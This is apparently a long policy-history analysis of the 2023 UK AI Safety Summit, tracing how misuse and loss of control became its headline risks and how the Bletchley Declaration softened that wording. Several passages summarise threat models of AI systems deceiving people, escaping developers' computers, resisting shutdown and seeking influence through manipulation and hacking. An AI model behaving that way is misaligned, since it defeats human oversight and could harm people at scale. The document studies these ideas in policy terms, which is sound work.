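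Open Philanthropy answered a similar accusation in 2025, during an American dispute with the investor David Sacks, who blamed its "propaganda money" for public fear of AI. It said it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage the risks and realise the benefits (Fortune, 2025). That reply defended its intentions but did not address The Citizens' better point, which was about the range of advice ministers received. GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* recalled worries that Britain had leaned too far towards the movement, but found that the summit's programme left plenty of room for other discussions.

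### What the companies stood to gain

The Citizens also argued that talk of a distant apocalypse benefited large technology companies by drawing attention away from the harm they were already doing. New safety rules might then "pull up the drawbridge" against smaller competitors. Altman did support licences for the makers of the largest models, which an established company could afford more easily than a new one. Hassabis had invested in Clifford's company, and officials quoted him praising the summit when they announced it. OpenAI joined the Cambridge centre and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in a response to a British review of computing power, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

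But the companies did not all support the government's focus on safety. Dunn reports that Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who was then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained about it. A former official remembered him telling the government, "You're putting people off AI." Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement either. The focus on safety is therefore hard to treat as a plan by the whole industry, though the companies that did support it could still have hoped to benefit.

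The dispute over access to models is better evidence of company power. According to TIME, officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, and giving them to one government would have encouraged others to ask. Officials found they could run most of the tests they wanted through a chat interface and dropped the request. They also decided that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than getting the weights. The companies gave way on a smaller point, agreeing not to keep logs of the government's tests.

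The companies had considerable influence over how Britain tested their models, but there is much less evidence that they chose which risks Britain worried about. If they wanted rules that would keep out competitors, they did not get them, since Sunak rejected quick regulation and Britain introduced no licences. The companies' supporters could also point out that executives had voiced these fears before it was useful to do so. Hendrycks called the extinction statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously expressed their concerns only in private. Even if the executives were sincere, their companies may still have gained from airing those concerns publicly.

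### Famous scientists and a role for Britain

Sunak gave his own explanation in his London speech on 12 June, saying that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about dangers including "the most extreme risks of all". The most important of these pioneers were Hinton and Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton had left Google in May to speak more freely, so his warning is hard to dismiss as marketing.

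Their reputation helps explain the timing. Ord had published his estimate in 2020 and Russell had taken his argument to BBC listeners in 2021, but by the end of that year the government had produced only a sentence and some modest promises. By the summer of 2023, ministers had used ChatGPT, and two of the people whose research had made it possible were saying they were frightened. The argument had changed little since 2021, but it was now much harder for politicians to ignore.

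Scientists disagreed about the risk, so their authority alone cannot explain why the government took up the concern. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed the extinction statement, and other researchers thought that bias and false answers deserved more attention. Ministers had to choose which experts to follow, and Sunak had political reasons to prefer those whose warnings supported holding an international meeting.

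Britain had no leading foundation model of its own, and Google had owned DeepMind since 2014. Dunn concludes that Sunak had little choice but to present the country as a convener of discussions. The New Statesman reported during the summit that the government wanted Britain seen as a world leader on AI regulation, while keeping rules light enough to attract AI companies' European headquarters. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government gave the Prime Minister credit for trying to lead, despite complaints about a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden" agenda.

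This best explains why there was a summit at all, and Sunak's supporters would hardly deny it. It explains less well why the summit focused on extreme risks. A prime minister who wanted a diplomatic success could have held a meeting about jobs or disinformation. But the European Union was already writing a law that covered many everyday uses of AI, and no government had yet taken the lead on the most extreme risks. The scientists had made concern about those risks respectable, and the Oxford and Berkeley researchers could supply an account of them that they had already developed.

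## Why the agenda named misuse and loss of control and left out other harms

By 2019, people who wrote about the dangers of AI usually divided them into misuse and accidents. In an accident, a system does something nobody intended, as when a driverless car misreads the road and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division "misses a great deal" and added a third category, structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the circumstances in which people make decisions. At the time, Dafoe ran a centre for AI governance within Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Zwetsloot was one of its research affiliates.

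The European railway system before the First World War may have contributed to harm without malfunctioning or being misused. On one prominent view, its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start the war and widen it. AI might similarly help countries find each other's nuclear missiles and submarines. A government that feared losing its weapons in a surprise attack might then escalate first, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

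Structural causes can also lie behind what looks like an ordinary accident. Investigators of a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, though commentators had earlier blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

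*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) used a narrower scheme. It proposed tests for general-purpose models that might cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Its 21 authors included Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano and Dafoe, who was by then at Google DeepMind.

The tests would check a model for nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, deceiving people, helping someone obtain weapons and escaping from the developer's computers. They would also check whether it tended to behave badly, for example by resisting shutdown or pursuing long-term goals that nobody had given it. A model with enough dangerous capabilities could cause a disaster if a person misused it, or if it was misaligned and used those capabilities itself.

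Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left out structural risks and the risk that a model does an important job badly, though they considered both important. Testing a model reveals little about structural risks, which depend mostly on the society around it, and testers already had ways to measure accuracy. These are sensible reasons to limit a paper about testing, but weaker reasons to limit a meeting of governments, which can discuss labour markets and elections as well as models.

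### Whether the summit borrowed its two categories

The summit's two categories, misuse and loss of control, closely resemble the 2023 scheme. The agenda and the scheme both cover general-purpose frontier models, pair deliberate misuse with a failure of alignment, and leave out incompetent systems and most structural harm.

Loss of control is an outcome that can happen without misalignment, which is a property of a model that a test might detect. The officials' discussion paper included the gradual handover of decisions to AI under loss of control. That handover is a structural risk by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition, since it can happen without malice or malfunction. So one kind of structural risk entered the summit under the heading of loss of control, while job losses, which have much the same cause, did not.

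Officials could have learned about the 2023 scheme from Bengio and Christiano, who sat on the Taskforce's advisory board. Its vice-chair, Matt Clifford, was also responsible for connecting the Taskforce's work to the summit preparations, according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). But the introduction to the summit cites no source for its two categories. Officials wrote only that their definition of frontier AI drew on those of "various civil society and corporate actors". It is plausible that they borrowed the categories from the 2023 scheme, but the similarity does not prove it, because the older division into misuse and accidents was common by 2019 and Stuart Russell had listed misuse separately from loss of control in 2020.

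### From one example to four roundtables

When the UK government announced the summit's objectives on 4 September 2023, it promised to focus on risks that the most powerful AI systems create or significantly worsen. It gave only one example, access to information that could undermine biosecurity, and did not mention loss of control. Ministers gave Parliament the same single example on 19 September.

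Three days later, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that the main risks of frontier AI would come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives" (*Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly*, 2023). He also told the assembly that the summit would deal with the danger of "losing control of the machines" (quoted in LBC, *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines*, 2023).

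The UK government first published its *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023) on 25 September, according to the document's update log. Loss of control was now one of two headline risks, and misadventure was no longer included. That left no obvious place for ordinary failures. For example, if a hospital's software misses tumours because its developers trained it badly, nobody has misused it, and the doctors haven't lost control of it because they can still stop using it.

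On 16 October, the UK government published a programme with four roundtables on risk, adding unpredictable leaps in capability and the integration of AI into society to misuse and loss of control. People might fail to foresee harm because of a leap in capability, which could lead to either misuse or loss of control. The session on society was a bigger change because it covered election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality, some of which officials had left to other forums three weeks earlier.

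The session may have been a response to criticism. On the day the Taskforce changed its name, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies AI and society, had asked for a broad agenda. In *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) divided the harms into four groups and argued that all of them could reasonably count as safety problems. One group, supply-chain harm, appears in none of the government's lists. It includes poor working conditions for people who help build AI systems.

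| Scheme | Categories | Left out or left to others |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, February 2019 | Misuse, accident, structure | None stated |
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Misuse, misalignment | Structural risks, incompetent systems |
| Davies and Birtwistle, 7 September 2023 | Accident, misuse, supply chain, structure | None stated |
| Dowden, 22 September 2023 | Misuse, misadventure, misalignment | None stated |
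| Summit introduction, 25 September 2023 | Misuse, loss of control | Misinformation, bias, mass automation |
| Summit programme, 16 October 2023 | Misuse, leaps in capability, loss of control, integration into society | None stated |

Misuse and loss of control remained the main categories despite the extra sessions. After the summit, Clifford still named them in *What does the future of AI look like?* as the two areas of greatest potential risk. But delegates at a session on national policy treated societal harm as a third category, listing "misuse, loss of control, and wider societal harms", according to the UK government's roundtable summaries in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

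On 8 November, Clifford told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that by safety the government meant "really two things" (*Oral evidence*, 2023). The first was what powerful systems can do and who has access to them. The second was how far a system's actions match its user's intentions. This is close to Shevlane and colleagues' questions about what a model can do and whether it would do it, but matching a user's intentions doesn't rule out harm, since the user could be a terrorist. When the committee's chair asked whether bias was also a safety risk, Clifford said it was.

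### Testing the government's reason

Officials wrote in the introduction that they did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias or mass automation. The UK government thought these issues were best handled through each country's own policies and existing international processes, including those of the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7. For its own policy, it pointed to its white paper on regulation. It thought the summit should complement this work rather than duplicate it.

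Britain had little to gain from repeating the discussions in these forums. But CSIS pointed out that nine of the countries at Bletchley did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership. They included China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Although the United Nations was open to all nine, they had no seat in most of the bodies that were supposed to handle the excluded harms.

The white paper was an even weaker substitute. The government had left bias out of the summit's headline risks partly because the white paper would deal with it, but it also delayed the next step on the white paper until after the summit. Its consultation had received more than 400 responses, and in September ministers told Parliament that they would reply later in the year so that they could take account of the summit's outcome.

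Officials also applied the rule about existing forums inconsistently. The summit discussed biological weapons even though almost every country represented at Bletchley had joined the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention was not written with language models in mind, which is a fair reason to have discussed the subject anyway. The same reason applies to bias, since many laws against discrimination were not written with language models in mind either, but officials left bias to others.

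The focus on the frontier also does not explain every exclusion. In September, officials had promised to cover harms that the most powerful systems significantly worsen, and better models can produce more convincing misinformation. According to the UK government's summary, people at its own consultation events feared that advances in AI would make deepfakes and disinformation worse and that this could threaten democracy.

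The technology department gave Tech Monitor a simpler defence, saying that frontier models could do severe harm and were developing quickly. Clifford told MPs much the same. OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4, and he expected companies to release models in 2024 that had received 10 to 100 times that investment. He said that even the developers could not predict what those models would be able to do.

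Ministers thought that some possible harms were much worse than others and that time was short, which explains the agenda better than the existence of other forums does. That judgement is defensible, but officials made it harder for critics to challenge by presenting it as a division of labour between international bodies. The government also made the division less strict before the summit opened, promising that the new AI Safety Institute would study "social harms like bias and disinformation" as well as more extreme risks.

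### Present harms and missing voices

Davies and Birtwistle's main objection was that risk depends heavily on where people use a system, as well as on its capabilities. A program that sifts job applications can discriminate against thousands of people even if it is years behind the frontier. Shevlane and colleagues had made nearly the opposite point about laws that regulate particular uses, arguing that a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous even in a setting that looked harmless.

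Both points are sound, but they apply to different harms. If a model can help someone design a virus, its intended use matters little. When an algorithm decides who gets a loan, the harm depends heavily on who checks the decisions and whether applicants can appeal. A summit about frontier models was therefore well suited to addressing virus design but poorly suited to addressing lending decisions.

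Davies and Birtwistle also warned that a definition of safety based mainly on extreme risks "would in practice place all existing AI systems out of scope". This overstated the problem for misuse, because the misuse session also covered recent models, but it was more accurate for loss of control.

On 30 October, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, a campaign for public influence over data and AI, organised the letter. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main American union federation. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, quoted their examples of harm already happening: algorithms dismissing workers and profiling loan applicants by postcode, and police using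 discredited software to predict crime.

The signatories objected to the guest list as much as to the agenda, and thought the two were connected. They thought the companies that built frontier systems were helping to shape the rules while the workers and communities most affected by AI had little say. UKTN (2023) reported that Clifford had said the places would be split roughly equally among ministers, company chief executives, academics and civil society. Some critics therefore attended, but no trade union could expect much influence when civil society as a whole had about a quarter of the places.

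The government answered that it had consulted widely, with 24 events before the summit. Participants could comment on the agenda, but most came too late to choose its headings. Officials published the two headline categories on 25 September, and the first of the four main events took place on 11 October. Two of the four happened after the programme came out.

Some attendees agreed with critics outside the summit. The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, asked for more trade unions, workers and "ordinary people" at future summits, according to Computer Weekly. On the first day, a group of civil-society participants published the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). They asked governments to start by enforcing existing laws, and warned that treating a small part of the industry as the main experts would give it more power.

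Two of the signatories are surprising. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford researcher, had chaired the government's own roundtable on societal risks that day. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank behind *Future Proof*, had spent years urging ministers to take extreme risks seriously. Its signature is good evidence that some people worried about catastrophe did not want the government to neglect present harms.

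Other critics borrowed the language of extreme risk. Delegates at Schaake's roundtable concluded that known frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy" and to human rights. In a speech at the American embassy in London on the same day, the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, asked whether it was not existential for an old man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. This was effective politics, but it changed the meaning of "existential". Even if the man's loss was terrible, other people could still fix the algorithm afterwards, whereas the signatories of the extinction statement feared a disaster that would leave nobody to repair the damage.

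### Whether distant risks suit the companies

Some critics went further and argued that companies benefit when governments worry about the distant future. Müller and Spielkamp made this argument some time after the summit in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They argued that a company's profits are safe if a superintelligence stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone. Meanwhile, in their view, the company can fund safety research and look responsible without paying for the harm its products already do.

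Müller and Spielkamp also objected to the mathematics behind some arguments about extreme risk. In these calculations, even a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would prevent trillions of future lives can outweigh any harm to people alive today. They accepted that work on present harms and work on future harms could in theory support each other, but they thought this was impossible for people who always prioritize whichever harm has the largest expected toll.

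This is a fair criticism of setting priorities by counting future lives, but the summit's organisers did not justify the agenda that way. The claim about profits is also incomplete, because measures against extreme risks can cost companies money long before any catastrophe. Mandatory testing delays a product, and delegates in the loss-of-control session raised the possibility of a pause in development, which would delay many. Companies benefit from talk about distant risks mainly when it does not lead to rules, as was roughly the case at Bletchley.

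*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into steps that each need evidence. The first step is that such talk increases hype and investment in AI. Investment did rise, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and it could have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk did attract money, somebody would still have to show that the extra money made people neglect present harms. Companies also have reasons to worry about these harms, which can damage their brands.

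Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which had advised the government since 2021, was more conciliatory. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), he welcomed both the agreement on frontier AI and the declaration's mention of fairness, privacy and bias. He wrote that these problems affect a huge range of systems already in use, often at the expense of vulnerable people, and that a focus on frontier risks "must not detract from the crucial work of addressing these concrete harms". He agreed with the critics about what should happen but did not explain how a government could ensure it.

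Others questioned whether anyone had to choose between current and long-term risks. *Nature* had published an editorial in June 2023 urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the editorial, asks why people should not care about both short-term and long-term risks, and about the connections between them. Davies and Birtwistle had already suggested that testing a system before release and making its developer accountable can help with both kinds of harm, so the work "need not be a zero-sum game".

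That argument is persuasive for testing, but some of the remedies have little in common. Giving workers a legal right to challenge a dismissal by algorithm does almost nothing to stop a system from escaping its developer's computers. Ministers have to decide which remedies to work on first.

### What the experiments found

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

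The researchers assigned one group of participants to read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a short opening text. A second group read five about immediate dangers such as bias, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

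Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be. Reading about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the warnings distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time, but they mostly did not.

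| Experiment | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| May 2024 | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| May 2024 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| June 2024 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| June 2024 | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| June 2024 | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
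| June 2024 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. The values here are adjusted for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested across the three experiments. The only sign of distraction is the fall in perceived impact in May, which narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05. It did not reappear in June, when the sample was larger. In June, participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

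The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline distracts people from bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about the effect of months of news coverage, since each participant read only five headlines and answered soon afterwards. They also took place after the summit, so they cannot show how people reacted to the warnings of 2023.

The experiments show even less about a government. A person can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about bias. But ministers have limited time, officials and money, and Bletchley had two days and a limited number of seats. Whatever the public thinks, time the technology secretary uses for loss of control is not available for hiring algorithms. Similarly, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human-like, counts the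 experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

Finding out whether the summit held back work on present harms would require comparing what the government did about them with what it would have done without the summit. The delay to the white paper is a small piece of evidence that other work had to wait, but ministers might have delayed it for any large summit on AI, including one about bias. There is also evidence that the summit helped draw attention to other harms. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment* (2023), the committee's chair used the occasion to demand the same urgency for near-term problems. In August, his committee had listed 12 challenges for governing AI, and the summit gave him a better chance to press ministers about them.

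## What official wording kept, softened and dropped

British ministers and officials described loss of control in six main texts between 25 September and 2 November 2023. One warns that humanity might lose control of a superintelligence and die out. Another raises concern about "issues of control" in a sentence that doesn't mention a machine. The Bletchley Declaration, which is among the vaguest of the six, is the only one that other governments signed.

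The UK government's introduction to the summit, published first, has a single line on loss of control. Its discussion paper on frontier AI, dated 25 October, has a full chapter on it. Sunak addressed the subject on 26 October in a speech at the Royal Society in London (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). On 1 November, the government published summaries of the summit's roundtables, including the one on loss of control, which Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, had chaired. The Declaration came out the same day, and the government published a Chair's statement summarising the whole meeting on 2 November.

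| Text | Who acts? | How likely? | How bad? | Reversible? | What should be done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | A superintelligence with its own goal | A "plausible default outcome" | Existential catastrophe | No, the machine would prevent correction | Solve the control problem before building one |
| Russell, 2019–2023 | A machine with a badly stated objective | The standard model "leads to" it | "Civilization-ending" | Not once the machine can protect its off switch | Build machines that are unsure what people want |
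| Summit introduction, 25 September | Not stated | It "could emerge" | Not stated | Not stated | International discussion |
| Discussion paper, 25 October | People who hand over decisions, AI systems, or bad actors who instruct them | Experts disagree | "Potentially catastrophic" | Perhaps not, it "could be permanent" | More research |
| Sunak, 26 October | A "super intelligence" | Only in "the most unlikely" cases | Extinction | Not stated | Government testing and an expert panel, with no rush to regulate |
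| Teo's roundtable, 1 November | Future systems that take unexpected decisions | Unclear whether it could ever happen | Possibly existential | Not stated | Testing, limits on handing over decisions, perhaps a pause |
| Declaration, 1 November | Not stated | It "may arise" | "Serious, even catastrophic" | Not stated | Research, cooperation and safety testing |
| Chair's statement, 2 November | Not stated | Not stated, but "particularly pressing" | Among "the most extreme risks of all" | Not stated | Government-led testing before release, with bolder ideas left for later |

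Officials mostly left out whether people could recover from a loss of control. Bostrom's argument depends on the answer, because a project that gets only one try must solve the control problem in advance. Extinction is permanent, and so is an existential catastrophe as Ord defined it, so Sunak and Teo's delegates at least implied that there might be no second chance. The Declaration does not imply this, and a government that read nothing else could reasonably have treated loss of control as something people could recover from, like a bad industrial accident.

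### Two factors and two requirements

In its discussion paper, the fullest official account, the UK government named two factors behind a loss of control: people handing over decisions to AI, and AI systems actively seeking influence.

The handover begins because a company or country that lets software make decisions may save money or get ahead of a rival. People also tend to trust software too much. Officials cited a Deloitte survey in which 43% of people who used generative AI wrongly believed that its answers were always correct. As the economy comes to depend on AI, it costs more to keep people in charge or to put them back in charge. AI may also change systems such as finance in ways that nobody fully understands, so removing the AI becomes risky. Officials compared the handover to climate change, which is hard to stop even though many people can see it happening.

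An active loss of control requires both a disposition to reduce human control and the capabilities to succeed. A program that tries to avoid being shut down but can only send text to one alert engineer lacks the capabilities. A highly skilled hacking program has them, but if it stops whenever its operators tell it to, it lacks the disposition.

A bad actor could supply the disposition by instructing a system to resist control. Officials also argued, in four steps, that it could arise by itself:

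1. Nobody has worked out how to make sure that an advanced AI system has the goals its developers intended.
2. Researchers have already seen systems pursue unintended goals in the laboratory.
3. Having less human control would help with many possible unintended goals.
4. Future systems may consistently do whatever advances their goals.

The third step is a cautious version of Bostrom's instrumental convergence. Officials claimed only that reducing human control would be useful for many goals. They addressed whether a system would act on this in a separate step, which they qualified with "may". Critics such as Thorstad have focused on this gap between what would be useful to a system and what it would do.

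The capabilities officials listed were manipulation, hacking, and the ability to survive and spread across computer networks. They had the most evidence for manipulation. In an online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model set up to favour one opinion on it, and they were considerably more likely to agree with that opinion afterwards. One user of a companion chatbot described themselves as "happily retired from human relationships". These findings show that software can influence people who aren't on their guard, but they don't show that it can deceive trained staff who are watching for deception. Officials judged that the capabilities of 2023 were not enough to pose a significant risk.

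### What the footnotes reveal

The footnotes to this chapter are the best evidence of where the official category came from. Officials wrote that AI might steer society against its long-term interests "even without any intention by any AI developer", and note 262 cites Christiano's *What failure looks like* and Critch's post about the production web for this claim. Both sources for this passive half of the category are blog posts from the alignment community, one of them by a member of the paper's review panel.

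The discussion of active loss of control rests on the older argument. Note 269 cites chapter 7 of *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom sets out instrumental convergence, for the claim that many unintended goals would be easier to achieve with less human control. Note 270, on systems that consistently pursue their goals, cites Carlsmith's report and a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues that applies the argument to neural networks. Officials also mentioned researchers who see an active loss of control as the default result of the way AI is developing, and note 272 supports this with an article about Russell that has the phrase "civilization-ending" in its title.

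In the chapter, officials took the machine's motive from Bostrom but left out most of his account of how it would win, including the intelligence explosion, the decisive strategic advantage and the treacherous turn. They cited Russell's warning but left out his remedy, a machine that is uncertain about what people want. The chapter explains why a machine might resist being switched off, but doesn't mention that researchers had spent years looking for designs that wouldn't. None of its notes refers to the research on corrigibility or to the off-switch game.

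Officials wrote that many experts thought the risk very unlikely, that some thought it distracted from present harms, and that some doubted whether anyone could assess such scenarios. The only source they cited for these views was an essay by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, which appeared in two notes. The UK government had warned that the paper would concentrate on evidence for risks, but the notes gave readers little help in following up the sceptics' case.

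The notes show which works the drafters relied on, but not whether ministers had read any of them or whether the drafters found the arguments convincing.

### What officials added

Bostrom and Russell were mainly concerned with machines more capable than people. Officials discussed people handing decisions to AI before they discussed machines that seek power. They began with recommendation algorithms and medical software already in use that they considered misaligned.

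This made the risk easier to imagine, but some of the examples fit poorly. For its example of misdiagnosis by medical software, the UK government cited an article on how IBM's Watson "overpromised and underdelivered" in healthcare. Such a system may just work badly. Calling it misaligned reintroduces the ordinary failures that had no obvious place under the summit's two headings. It also suggests a continuum from a disappointing medical product to a machine that takes over, although a takeover would require a disposition and capabilities that the medical product doesn't have.

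The recommendation algorithm is a better example because, as at the start of Christiano's story, companies keep using it to make money even though it optimizes for the wrong goal.

Yoshua Bengio's writing and his July 2023 testimony to the US Senate gave officials the idea of a bad actor who tells a system to preserve itself. In a footnote, officials added their own concern that some safeguards may make a system less capable, so a person willing to remove them could run a more powerful system than responsible developers do.

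### The draft that still had an acting machine

An early version of the Declaration was more direct. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported on a draft dated 16 October and sent to the summit's guests. The draft attributed the most significant risks to misuse or to "issues of control", meaning that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence" and leave people with less control. The National (2023) quoted the same passage.

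British officials used almost identical words in the discussion paper, which describes AI systems that "actively seek to increase their own influence". The paper is dated 25 October, the day by which they had hoped to settle the Declaration. The Declaration left the idea out, even though officials were still willing to publish it under their own name at about the time they expected to finish negotiating.

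The negotiators made several smaller changes in the same direction:

- misuse and control problems had been behind "the most significant of these risks", and became the source of "substantial risks";
- catastrophic harm had come from the "most dangerous capabilities" of AI models, and now came from the "most significant" ones;
- developers had a special responsibility for systems that were "potentially dangerous", and now for ones that were "potentially harmful".

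Each of these edits was minor, but together they removed the word "dangerous" from every passage that the two news reports quoted. The negotiators kept the word "catastrophic", which Sunak had wanted other countries to accept. They changed the draft's "significant, even catastrophic, harm" to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which is if anything slightly stronger.

### "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent"

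This phrase is what remained of loss of control in the text that countries signed. Almost every word in it made agreement easier.

"Unintended" contrasts with "intentional misuse" just before it in the sentence, and together the two terms divide risks by whether somebody meant to cause them, much like the old division between misuse and accidents. The wording also seems to leave out the bad actor who deliberately tells a system to escape control, whom officials had included a week earlier.

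"Issues of control" is much weaker than "loss of control". It could describe a car that pulls slightly to the left as well as one whose brakes have failed. It also leaves open who is supposed to have control, whether the developer, the user, a government or humanity as a whole.

"Relating to" connects control with alignment without making one the cause of the other. A misaligned system might escape control, or people might fail to correct a system's goals because they had already lost control of it. A signatory could believe either, or only that the two problems tend to occur together.

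"Human intent" replaced "values and intentions," the phrase in the summit introduction. Governments that disagree about values can still agree that a machine should do what people intend. But intent is a lower standard, because a system that tracks a government's critics exactly as the government intends is aligned with human intent.

The final wording does not mention superintelligence, extinction or machines taking action. It is softer than the draft but also broader. The draft described only systems that seek influence, the most disputed kind of loss of control. The final phrase can also cover people gradually handing over decisions they did not mean to give up. Even the video recommender that makes its users angry would count, since its engineers never intended that effect.

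The UK government's published text still includes the possibility of catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional", but this comes three sentences after the phrase about control. A careful reader can connect the unintentional kind with loss of control. However, the sentence just before it names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, and officials had mostly discussed those under misuse.

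The category appears again where the countries encourage companies and others to be open about their plans to measure and reduce potentially harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". The wording is vague, but 28 countries and the EU had agreed that developers should have a plan for loss of control.

### Stronger language in other texts

Ministers and officials were much blunter in statements that no other government had to sign. At the Royal Society, Sunak raised the risk that humanity "could lose control of AI completely" through superintelligence, a word absent from both the Declaration and the summit introduction. He then quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which was deliberately broad but, straight after his remark about superintelligence, sounded like a warning about AI escaping human control.

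He coupled the warning with reassurance, saying that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. He said he was acting anyway because the consequences would be so serious and because many of AI's biggest developers were themselves worried.

Teo's roundtable went further by considering limits on development. According to the UK government's summary, delegates agreed that current systems were fairly easy to control because they needed prompting and usually failed at long plans. It was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. Yet delegates thought that some near-term restrictions on frontier development, or "potentially even a pause", might be right. They noted that this would work only if governments could stop bad actors from getting round the rules.

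The most striking sentence in the roundtable summary had already appeared, almost word for word, in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. This paper by the UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, came out with the discussion paper. It said there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, "if misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". The summary dropped the sentence's opening reference to "significant uncertainty" and added the word "currently". Either the delegates adopted the British wording or a British official supplied it when writing up the discussion.

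The caveats changed more than the sentence did. In the original, officials immediately added that many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely, and that a system would have to outpace people's countermeasures, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. The Journal (2023) quoted an even more sceptical passage from the same paper, on a "risk with very low likelihood and few plausible routes". The roundtable summary is less sceptical than the text it came from, even though delegates from many countries had taken part. It describes the question as one that AI researchers are actively discussing.

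At another roundtable, on the role of scientists, delegates called for "non-removable off switches". The Chair's statement includes a similar idea for later meetings, that any AI running critical infrastructure would need an "infallible off-switch". Russell's example of the coffee-fetching robot shows why such a switch is hard to guarantee, but the official texts present it as a feature that developers could simply add.

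The UK government used the Chair's statement to restore some of the force that the Declaration had lost. It described loss of control, misuse and leaps in capability as "particularly pressing", and placed loss of control among the most extreme risks that its new AI Safety Institute would study. Participants had also discussed whether governments should sometimes presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe.

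In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) listed social harms, misuse and "the most extreme risks of even losing control of AI completely". He then said that every country present had signed a statement on "the nature of all those risks". This overstated the Declaration, whose signatories had accepted "issues of control" but nothing about losing control completely. Outside government, CSIS also kept the stronger idea, summarising the summit's discussion of the subject under the label "rogue AI".

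### Scientific caution

Experts disagreed about whether an AI system could ever escape control, so officials may have softened the Declaration to keep it accurate. This explanation fits the discussion paper, in which nearly every claim about active loss of control comes with a "may" or a note that experts dispute it.

Caution about the odds explains the Declaration's wording less well. The draft already said only that a machine "may" seek influence, and a cautious editor could have added that many experts thought this unlikely. Removing the mention of such a machine made the sentence less informative without making it more accurate about the odds. The negotiators also kept "catastrophic", which is at least as strong a claim.

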